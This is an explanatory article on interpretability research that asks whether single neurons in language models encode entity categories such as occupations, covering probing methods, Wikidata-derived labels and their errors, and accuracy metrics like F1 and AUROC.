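# Whether individual neurons in language models encode entity categories such as occupations

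## Neurons, entity categories and what "encode" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Doing this well requires facts. A model that continues "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" with "soccer" must have learned something about Messi in training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, want to know where these facts are stored and in what form. One simple proposal is that the network may contain single neurons that stand for entity categories, which are classes of named things, such as athlete, politician or singer.

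When a language model processes the surname "Messi", thousands of its neurons take on a value. The question is whether any of them has a high value because Messi is an athlete, and so would also have a high value for Serena Williams and a low one for Angela Merkel. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. How to interpret any answer depends on what a neuron is and what "encode" means, and people use "encode" in at least three different senses.

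### From a surname to an activation

Models process text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words or fragments. "Harvard" is one token after a space, but without the space it splits into "Har" and "vard". Many surnames also split into fragments, and a single fragment may not identify anyone. Researchers therefore often record neuron activations at the last token of a name, when the model has processed the whole name.

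For each token, the model maintains a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. It begins as a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, which is how the vector at "Messi" can contain information about "Lionel". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters.

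The neurons in question are the elements of these MLP layers. Write h for the residual-stream vector at the last token of the surname. One neuron then computes

a = σ(w · γ(h) + b)

Here γ rescales the vector, w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and σ is a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones close to zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has an output vector v, and the layer adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ (plus a constant) to the stream. So w determines which inputs activate a neuron, and v determines what the neuron then adds to the stream. Many newer models, including Llama, multiply σ's output by a second weighted sum of h before the output step, and researchers then usually treat the product as the activation. Gurnee and colleagues count about 12,000 neurons in the smallest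 of their models and about 524,000 in the largest.

There is little reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean something on its own. Layers take their input from the stream through a linear map and add their output through another, so one could rotate the entire space, rotate all the matrices to match, and get a model with the same behaviour but completely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no "privileged basis".

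The nonlinearity breaks this symmetry because σ acts on each neuron separately. For example, if σ replaces negative numbers with zero, two neurons with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the network's computation depends on which directions its neurons lie along, and training can align useful distinctions with those directions.

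This is only a reason to look. The theory also implies that residual-stream coordinates should not be special, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that they are in practice, and tentatively attribute this to a quirk of Adam, the standard training algorithm. Still, newer evidence favours the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of components that would reproduce its choice between "is" and "are" after a given subject. Sets built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets built from the coordinates of the same layers' outputs, and with a better search method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. However, this result concerns grammar and a group of neurons, so it doesn't show that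 a single neuron encodes an entity category.

### Probes, mixed neurons and learned features

Researchers usually study this kind of question with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure, in which researchers run the model on many labelled inputs, record its internal activations, and train a separate, simple classifier to predict the label from them, without changing the model. A dense probe may use every activation in a layer. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1 it becomes a single-neuron probe, which classifies an input as "athlete" or "not an athlete" by whether that neuron's activation is above or below a cut-off. Single neurons are also easy to search, because a layer of 10,000 neurons has only 10,000 candidates for k = 1 but about 50 million pairs for k = 2.

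Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing. Single-neuron probes would find every property of the input if each property had its own monosemantic neuron.

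The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. ("Feature" has no settled definition; roughly, it is a property of the input that a person would recognise.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Gurnee and colleagues found a case in real language models. They picked three neurons that all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, some more strongly, but the three have few of those phrases in common. The sum of their activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text they checked, which a probe on a single neuron would have done poorly. The category "athlete" could also be represented by several neurons together, even if no single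 neuron separates it well.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second neuron gives the lower loss, so training on next-token prediction can favour polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

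A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train separately to rewrite the model's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d's are fixed directions and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given input. Each unit of this dictionary is a sparse autoencoder feature. For a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with anything from 512 to 131,072 of them. A feature's direction generally runs across many neurons, so a clean "athlete" feature in such a dictionary is no evidence that the model has an athlete neuron.

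### Four things a neuron might track

A neuron that responds to "Michael Jordan" could be tracking at least four things: the individual, the category athlete, the topic of sport, or a relation, in this case the fact that the text calls for somebody's occupation. Idealised neurons of each kind would behave as follows.

| The neuron tracks | "Michael Jordan" | "Serena Williams" | "the playoffs" | "Marie Curie's occupation was" |
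|---|---|---|---|---|
| an individual (Michael Jordan) | high | low | low | low |
| a category (athlete) | high | high | low | low |
| a topic (sport) | high | high | high | low |
| a relation (occupation) | low | low | low | high |

Some neurons may represent a particular person or place. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) took 200 well-known people and places, ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" through seven models, and ranked all MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded across the prompts for each entity. For Barack Obama, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is number 10,941 in layer 2. Most misspellings and variants of his name lead to the same neuron, which suggests that it responds to the person rather than to a particular spelling. The evidence that such neurons affect a model's output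 is stronger in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other six models.

Category and topic are much harder to distinguish. Their rows in the table differ in only one column, which contains no person's name. A researcher who records a neuron only on names of athletes and non-athletes will therefore get the same readings from a category neuron and a topic neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of politicians. On a list of names, a neuron for politicians looks just like a neuron for any political content, which would also fire on "The Democratic Party". The remedy is to record the neuron on ordinary text as well.

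A relation neuron would show the reverse pattern. Its activation would stay high when the person changes and drop when the question changes, for example from Curie's occupation to her birthplace. Arora and colleagues report something close to this for places. In prompts that give a city and call for the capital of its state, they found small sets of neurons that handle the step from the city to the state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer. These neurons are tied to a step in answering rather than to one city or to cities in general. Similar neurons for occupations could strongly affect a model's answers about Messi without carrying any information about whether he is an athlete.

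### Three claims inside "encodes"

"This neuron encodes *athlete*" can mean that one can predict from the neuron's activation whether an entity is an athlete. It can also mean that the neuron responds to athletes and to little else, or that the model uses the neuron, so changing its activation would change the model's output about athletes.

Philosophers of cognitive science have faced a similar problem with the word "represent". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from that literature. A pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can at least in principle be wrong. The third criterion is meant to explain errors. If the model calls a senator a tennis player, for example, a misfiring athlete neuron could be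 the reason. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task, but keeps close relatives of the other two. Most people who speak of "an athlete neuron" have in mind selectivity, the second of the three claims about neurons, but Harding's criteria don't require it. They concern whole patterns of activations, and a polysemantic neuron could well satisfy all three.

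A probe tests only the first claim. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) states that probes are "fundamentally unable to measure causal properties of representations". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could be using. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found direct evidence at the level of neurons that encoded and used information overlap only partly. They ranked the neurons of multilingual BERT, an older model, by their importance for grammatical properties such as number and gender. Two rankings were derived from probes, and a simpler one was based on differences between class averages. The simpler ranking did not do especially well when they fed its top neurons to a probe. But when they altered the top neurons from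 each ranking and observed the model's predictions, they found that the simpler ranking had identified more of the information the model uses.

A hypothetical neuron, N, illustrates how much the claims can differ. It is tested on 1,000 names, 200 of which belong to athletes, and exceeds its cut-off for 180 of the athletes and 20 of the other 800 people. So 90% of the names it flags belong to athletes, and it flags 90% of the athletes. N is therefore a very good single-neuron probe, and the first claim holds.

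Suppose we then measure N's activation on a large sample of ordinary text and collect 10,000 tokens on which it exceeds the same cut-off. Of these, 600 are athletes' names, 3,400 are other words from sports coverage, and 6,000 come from recipes. The second claim therefore fails. The list of names could not have shown this because it contained no recipes.

Finally, setting N's activation to zero changes neither the model's answers about which sport each athlete plays nor its confidence in them. Earlier layers add information about sport to the residual stream, and N's input weights w happen to overlap with it, so a rises whenever an athlete's name appears. But N's output vector v points in a direction that later layers barely use. The probe could not detect this because it uses only a, not v.

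A neuron can also affect what a model recalls about an entity without being a good probe for that entity's category. If the Obama neuron of Yona and colleagues responds only to Obama, it would be a poor single-neuron probe for "politician" because it would miss all the others. But when they multiplied its activation by −3, the model lost most of its ability to recall facts about Obama, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump barely changed.

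## How Wikidata labels become a test of a neuron

The hypothetical neuron N came with a list of 1,000 names and the correct job for each. A real experiment needs a source for such a list, and any faults in the list will affect the result. Gurnee and colleagues built theirs from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Each person's entry consists of properties and values. Angela Merkel's entry, for example, has "politician" as one value of the property "occupation". This value becomes the label that a probe has to predict.

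### From a database entry to an activation

Gurnee and colleagues started from a Wikidata dump, a downloadable copy of the whole database. They used it to make a table of names and occupations for every person with a value for the occupation property. Where several people shared a name, the researchers kept the entry with the most properties, as a rough measure of relevance.

They then searched for these names in the test set of the Pile, a large collection of text. The research group EleutherAI had trained the models they studied, the Pythia family, on the training portion of the same collection. They discarded any name that occurred only once. For each remaining match, they took a 128-token passage ending with the name, adding padding where the document had too little text before it. Excluding padding, the occupation dataset has 677,512 tokens, or about 113 per passage, so most names follow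 a good deal of real text.

No name could appear more than three times in a dataset. Without this limit, a few presidents could account for most of the politician examples, and a neuron that responds only to Barack Obama might be mistaken for a politician neuron.

Finally, they ran the models on the passages and gave the probes only the activations on the surname. First names are a strong clue to gender, and some occupations have many more men than women, so a neuron that responds to men's first names could partly predict "athlete". Using the surname weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because attention layers can carry information from "Serena" to "Williams".

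There are two datasets about jobs:

| Dataset | Passages | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 6,000 | actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher, singer |
| Sport | 5,000 | American football, association football, baseball, basketball, ice hockey |

Three more datasets, built the same way, cover people's sex or gender, whether they are alive, and whether they are Democrats or Republicans. Each class becomes a separate yes-or-no task, such as "actor or not". The occupation dataset has at most three passages per name, so it must contain at least 2,000 different names. A random split of the passages would still put some people in both the training and test data. This overlap matters little for a single-neuron probe, which learns only a cut-off and cannot memorise names, but a dense probe with thousands of weights could benefit from it.

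### What the politicians are compared with

A probe learns from positive examples, which have the label, and negative examples, which lack it. For "politician", the negatives in this dataset are passages that end with the names of actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers. Because every example names a person, a neuron that responds to people in general would fire on positives and negatives alike and score badly. But a neuron that responds to any political content would still score well, whichever names the dataset used.

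Gurnee and colleagues also consider the opposite design, in which the negatives are random tokens from ordinary text. Few random tokens are part of a person's name, so a neuron for people in general would look like a politician neuron. Random text also contains so little politics that a neuron for political content would classify most examples correctly.

| The neuron responds to | Negatives are people with other jobs | Negatives are random tokens |
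|---|---|---|
| politicians | high score | high score |
| any political content | high score | fairly high score |
| people in general | low score | fairly high score |

One of their other datasets shows how misleading random negatives can be. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 out of 1 on their main measure of accuracy. But when they counted everything that activated it, paper titles made up less than half. The rest were section titles, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the score much.

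One remedy is to use both kinds of negative. Gurnee and colleagues did this for some features of mathematical text. For example, to test for neurons that detect the numerator of a fraction, they took half of the negatives from denominators and half from random tokens. The negatives for politicians would similarly combine the names of other people with ordinary text, ideally including a lot of political text that names no one.

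However, even carefully chosen negatives rule out only the alternatives they contain. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to "social security" using 2,000 passages that end with the phrase, 4,000 in which another word follows "social", and 4,000 in which another word precedes "security". Many single neurons separated the phrase from these near misses almost perfectly, and only a wider range of text revealed that they were polysemantic, activating on other phrases as well.

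The six occupations also leave out the people who most resemble politicians. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) combines Wikidata with seven language editions of Wikipedia and sorts 2.29 million people by occupation. Politicians make up 14.2% of them. Another 13.2% are military figures, lawyers and judges, religious figures, business leaders or nobles, and none of these groups is a class in the occupation dataset. A neuron that responds to generals, judges and kings as well as to politicians could therefore get an excellent score for "politician".

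### How reliable the labels are

Wikidata can list several occupations for one person, and many people, like Ronald Reagan, who was an actor and then a politician, have more than one. In the occupation dataset, an average of 17% of examples are positive across the six tasks, or about one in six. The average would be higher if many passages were positive for two occupations, so nearly every passage must have just one of the six labels. Someone like Reagan must therefore be in only one class or missing from the dataset.

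Suppose 1,000 passages have the label "actor" and 5,000 don't, but 200 of those 5,000 are about people who also act. A perfect actor neuron would fire on all 1,200 passages about actors, but the probe would count 200 of these as mistakes, giving the neuron a precision of only 83%. Laouenan and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by comparing up to seven sources for each person. They took the most frequent occupation as the main one and, where appropriate, kept a second with an estimated weight. A probe could use such weights to leave out doubtful cases.

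The same problem arises when Wikidata's list of someone's occupations is incomplete. *Ten quick tips for editing Wikidata* warns that where a property often has several values, some or all of them may be missing or out of date. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) shows a similar gap in Wikidata's short descriptions, which are separate from the occupation property. The Spanish description of one man was just "Japanese musician", while the German one listed composer, pianist, producer and actor. If his occupation property also omitted "actor", he would be a negative example for that occupation.

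A missing occupation does less harm, because Gurnee and colleagues only included people who have a value for the property. Someone without one drops out and doesn't become a false negative.

It is hard to say how common these errors are, because there are few published measurements of the occupation property. Most research on Wikidata's quality concerns completeness, according to a literature review cited in *SQuIREL* (2026). *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) studies errors by looking at statements that editors removed, marked as deprecated or wrote in breach of the community's rules, but it covers Wikidata as a whole.

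Laouenan and colleagues come closest to an audit. Adding Wikipedia to Wikidata gave them 8.16% new occupations but only 2.72% new birth dates. They found very few errors for the best-documented people and an error rate of around 1% for the least notable. These figures are encouraging, but they don't establish that the labels are accurate enough for a probe, because the error rate isn't specific to occupations and the categories are broad. Actors and singers both belong to the "core" of culture, for example, so confusing the two wouldn't put anyone in the wrong category. Physicians and historians count as academics along with scientists, but someone building a "researcher" class might leave physicians out.

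Coverage also varies a lot between groups. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports that about 98–100% of 4,325 parliamentary speakers have entries for core properties such as occupation, but only about 24% have one for where they studied. In *Speaker Mining* (2026), a study of guests on public broadcasts, 37.7% of the people had no link to Wikidata and therefore no occupation data. A dataset built from Wikidata will over-represent groups that Wikidata's editors have documented well. Requiring a name to occur at least twice in the Pile's test set skews the sample further towards famous people, or at least common names.

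Common names may well cause more errors than Wikidata itself. The rule about shared names decides which entry supplies the label, regardless of whom a particular passage is about. The Pile includes scientific papers, court opinions and the emails of Enron employees, and many of the people in them share a name with someone famous. "Michael Jordan" in a paper on machine learning probably means the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan. If the basketball player has the fuller entry, the passage gets the label "athlete", and a neuron that correctly responds to a researcher is marked wrong.

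*Towards a Brazilian History Knowledge Graph* (2024) describes a project that used an automatic tool to match entries in a dictionary of Brazilian history to Wikidata. The tool found 46 possible entries for "Francisco Silva" alone. In a hand-checked sample of 25 people for whom it had found a match, four of the matches (16%) were wrong. The sample is small and the tool worked differently from the rule that Gurnee and colleagues used, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But it is many times higher than the 1% error rate that Laouenan and colleagues found for the facts in the entries.

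### What the preceding text gives away

Even with perfect labels, a passage could reveal a person's occupation before the name appears. For example, a model can infer that Jordan Ellis, an invented person, is an athlete from the sentence "After the quarterback threw his third interception, the coach sent on Jordan Ellis". By the time the model processes "Ellis", attention layers may have brought over information from "quarterback", and an athlete neuron may fire as strongly as it would for Lionel Messi. Because the probe uses only the activation, its result can't show whether the model had learned the person's occupation in training or inferred it from earlier words.

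Ending each passage at the name removes some of these clues, such as the words "the former president" after "Obama". But the text before the name remains, and it is usually about the person's field. One control would be to replace each name with an invented one and leave the rest of the passage unchanged. If the neuron's activation stayed high, the surrounding text would be the cause.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reuses all six occupation tasks in a collection of 113 datasets, which it runs on the newer models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports an accidental clue in another of these datasets, where the task is to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. One sparse autoencoder feature would rank a random AI text above a random human one 82% of the time, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts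 were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A single unit can thus do well for a reason that has little to do with the label, and a word like "quarterback" is a much better clue to someone's occupation than a full stop is to AI authorship.

### Bare names and biographies

The simplest way to avoid clues from surrounding text is to give the model only a name. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled the names and occupations of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, such as Cleopatra and Carl Sagan. They ran each name through the Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at its last token. Their probes predicted the year of death. Kantamneni and colleagues used the occupations of the same figures to test for "politician". For tasks such as "basketball or not", Kantamneni and colleagues took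 athletes' names from Stathead, a sports database. Jimmy Butler is a positive example for that task, and the baseball player Steve Balboni is a negative one.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting a question about the relevant fact before the name made little or no difference to their probes' results, but putting ten random tokens there made the results noticeably worse. So text before a name can make information the model has harder to find, as well as help by revealing the answer. Both effects could occur in the 128-token passages.

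A bare name also doesn't tell the model which Michael Jordan is meant, and the name itself can contain clues. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the historical figures with GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. A probe on these vectors explained 50% of the variation in the year of death without using a language model. Nearly all of this came from telling three broad eras apart, because the differences within each era explained only 4%. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the largest Llama-2 model explained about 84%, so the language model did much better than GloVe, but a good part of the task was easy.

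Something similar could happen with occupations. In the database of Laouenan and colleagues, religious and military figures are prominent until the early 15th century, while sport becomes the largest field after 1950. On a list that covers all of history, a neuron that responds to modern-sounding names would therefore predict "athlete" fairly well. A better test would compare athletes with other people from the same period and country. Another check is to change the names after training the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested their probe for historical figures this way, with altered spellings or the names of cartoon characters in the test data.

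De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies covering 28 occupations for *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in software that classifies people by job. They searched web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse", took the occupation from that first sentence, and removed the sentence. The classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest. In their made-up example, the rest of a nurse's biography still mentions her experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes".

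Each biography no longer states the person's occupation, but it still describes the job in detail. One of the team's classifiers recorded only which words occurred in a biography, not their order, and the team calls this a good baseline. Such a dataset can show whether a neuron responds to descriptions of nursing, but not whether the model has stored the fact that a particular person is a nurse. Most of these people are probably too obscure for the model to have stored their occupations anyway.

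*Bias in Bios* also suggests that using only surnames may not remove clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues repeated their tests after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The classifiers' accuracy still differed significantly between men and women in the same occupation, though by less than before. Other words in the biographies were evidently correlated with gender. In the Wikidata passages, the words before the name could also give clues to gender, as could the first name, which is still in the passage.

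| | Bare name | Name at the end of a passage | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | Gurnee and Tegmark; Kantamneni and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| What the model has to go on | the name alone | the name and, on average, over 100 tokens of earlier text | a description of the person's career |
| What a good score can show | the model connects the name with the occupation | information about the occupation is present at the surname | the model recognises an occupation from a description |
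| What else could explain it | the name suggests a period, country or gender | the passage reveals the job or its topic | words that are common in one occupation |

Bare names are the best of the three for testing whether a neuron encodes a stored fact about a person, as long as the negative examples are similar people. Passages are closer to how names normally appear in a model's input. Using the same people in both settings would show how much of a neuron's score depends on the surrounding text.

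### Facts that the model may not know

These labels describe the world, which may differ from what a particular model has learned about a person. If Wikidata correctly lists someone as a journalist but the model has never learned this, a journalist neuron would not be expected to fire on the name. The probe still counts a miss, although nothing is wrong with the neuron. A model can also mistake a politician for a journalist, and a neuron that accurately reflects this mistake would be counted as wrong too.

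The same mismatch can arise when the Wikidata labels are newer than the model's training data. The Pile dates from 2020, so a model trained on it could only have learned that Elizabeth II was alive. A Wikidata dump from after her death in September 2022 would correctly list her as dead. Occupations change less abruptly, but people sometimes move from acting or sport into politics.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest that probe scores depend heavily on how much a model has learned about the entities being tested. With the largest Llama-2 model, their probes explained 91% of the variation in the location of places around the world but only 36% for places within New York City. They had expected the lower New York score because most of those places are relatively obscure. The Llama-2 models also scored much higher than the Pythia models. They suspect this is due to training data, since Llama-2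 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The occupation study used only Pythia models, the smallest with 70 million parameters.

Using only names that occur at least twice in the test set helps select people the models have learned facts about, because such names probably occur in the training text as well. But a model may learn little about a person whose name occurs in its training text, and a name shared by dozens of obscure people can easily occur twice in the test set.

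A more direct approach is to ask the model for each person's occupation and then test the neurons only on people whose occupation it gives correctly. Gurnee and colleagues prompted models to classify people's occupations when they studied the effect of altering neurons, and the same method could be used here. Without such a filter, a low score could mean that the model hasn't learned the occupations, or that it has learned them but spreads the information over many neurons. A model guessing at random among six occupations would still be right about one time in six, so each person would need several differently worded questions.

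## How the accuracy of a single-neuron probe is measured

Once researchers have collected labelled passages and the activations on each surname, they test for an athlete neuron in three steps. They search a layer for the neuron that best separates athletes from everyone else, fit a cut-off to its activation, and count the mistakes this cut-off makes on passages they had set aside. Each step affects the final score, and so does the share of athletes among the passages, even though that share doesn't depend on the neuron.

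### Choosing one neuron out of thousands

Each layer of the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons. They compared five ways of picking the most useful ones.

The simplest is the mean difference, which Antverg and Belinkov had proposed for ranking neurons:

score = | average activation on athletes − average activation on others |

The absolute value bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, since a neuron with reliably low activation for athletes is as informative as one with reliably high activation.

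The mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose neuron A averages 5 on athletes and 4 on others, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group, while neuron B averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A has the larger mean difference, but if the activations in each group are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between a neuron's two averages misclassifies about 43% of people for A and about 2% for B. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between the groups by the variation within them.

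Mutual information measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(activation; label) = H(label) − H(label | activation)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If one person in six is an athlete, H(label) is 0.65 bits, so no neuron can score higher than that. A neuron can also have high mutual information with the label even when no single cut-off separates athletes from everyone else well. For example, a neuron that takes middle values on athletes and either very high or very low values on everyone else would get a very high score but make a poor probe.

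To rank neurons by L1 weights, researchers train a dense probe with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They then rank the neurons by the weights that remain. Gurnee and colleagues trace this ranking to *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), an early attempt to find individual neurons tied to linguistic properties. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses a related penalty that also lets groups of neurons keep their weights, on the grounds that neurons work in groups. A drawback for finding a single neuron is that each weight reflects what a neuron adds to all the others. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the probe may split the weight between them or drop one.

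Optimal sparse probing evaluates neurons jointly rather than one at a time. It searches for the set of k neurons whose classifier has the lowest error on the training passages, and tries to prove that no other set of that size does better.

### Fitting a cut-off

Whichever method picks the neuron, Gurnee and colleagues then fit a logistic regression to its activation a:

P(athlete) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αa + β))

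The probe predicts "athlete" when this probability is above one half. If α is positive, that happens when a is above −β/α, so fitting only sets the cut-off and which side of it counts as "athlete".

They also weighted the classes equally. When one person in six is an athlete, each athlete counts five times as much as each non-athlete during fitting. Without the weights, a probe on a mediocre neuron could do quite well by nearly always answering "no". The weights move the cut-off so that the probe finds more athletes but also mislabels more non-athletes. A different cut-off might therefore give the neuron a higher score.

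### Precision, recall and F1

Take 6,000 passages, of which 1,000 end with an athlete's name. Suppose that a neuron exceeds its cut-off for 90% of the athletes and 10% of the others. This gives 900 true positives (TP), 100 false negatives (FN), 500 false positives (FP) and 4,500 true negatives (TN). Precision is the share of the neuron's "athletes" who really are athletes, and recall is the share of athletes it finds:

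precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 1,400 = 0.64

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A neuron with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Precision and recall are often more informative than F1 itself. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as basketball players when the label is "athlete". Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs, which fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another neuron, with high precision and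 low recall for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use an imaginary neuron that fires on pets to show why neither precision nor recall is enough alone. They test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is perfect for the label "dog" because the neuron fires on both dogs, and precision is perfect for "animal" because the neuron fires only on animals. (They swap the definitions of the two terms because they predict the neuron's activity from the label.) F1 is 0.80 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 only for "pet", the correct label.

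### The share of positives

F1 has a less convenient property. Keep the neuron exactly as it was, firing on 90% of athletes and 10% of others, and change only how many of the 6,000 passages are about athletes:

| Athletes | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 | Matthews correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (one in two) | 2,700 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
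| 1,000 (one in six) | 900 | 500 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 60 (one in a hundred) | 54 | 594 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

F1 drops from 0.90 to 0.15 because the false positives come from an ever larger group of non-athletes and swamp the true positives.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the probe's answers and the labels, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

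MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, and a probe that ignores the activation scores about 0. Unlike F1, it uses the true negatives, but it still falls as athletes become rarer. Gurnee and colleagues computed both it and F1 and report that the results were largely the same.

AUROC is the probability that a random athlete has a higher activation than a random non-athlete, with ties counting half:

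AUROC = P(a₊ > a₋) + ½ P(a₊ = a₋)

Here a₊ is the activation on the athlete and a₋ is the activation on the non-athlete. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of athletes found against the share of non-athletes wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. A neuron that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. In the table, the neuron is either on or off, so the athlete has the higher activation in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, however many athletes there are. AUROC for a single neuron also requires no cut-off, only knowledge of whether the neuron activates more or less on athletes.

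Stability can be misleading, though. In the bottom row, the AUROC is still 0.90 even though 11 out of 12 people the neuron identifies as athletes are not athletes. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by altering the labels, for example by randomly deleting half of the positive ones. A good metric should drop clearly, since the altered labels no longer match the neuron. F1 passed their tests, but AUROC failed. Suppose a neuron fires on all 100 passages about athletes in a set of 10,000, and on no others. If we delete the athlete label from 50 of them, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but AUROC falls only to about 0.997, because the 50 unlabelled passages are few compared with the 9,900 on which the neuron is silent.

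Studies are also hard to compare because they use different metrics. For the same six occupation tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues report AUROC because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The neuron in the middle row would score 0.75 on one study's metric and 0.90 on the other's.

F1 scores aren't comparable between tasks either. Suppose a probe ignores the neuron and always answers "yes". Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of positives, so

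F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Answering "yes" to every passage gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced task such as "female or not", and 0.29 for an occupation where one passage in six is positive. These are the best expected scores possible without any information about the passages, because answering "yes" at random to only some of them scores lower on average. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore barely above the no-information score for gender but well above it for the occupation. It covers about 10% of the distance from the no-information score to 1 for gender, and about 58% for the occupation.

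### The study's averages

Gurnee and colleagues compared the selection methods on their whole collection of features. These scores are averages over models and features, with the best layer for each combination:

| Method | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
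| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

None of these scores is specific to occupations. The collection covers more than 100 features, from parts of speech and programming languages to whether a token begins with a capital letter, and only six are occupations. Scores for actors or journalists could be much lower than the average of 0.832.

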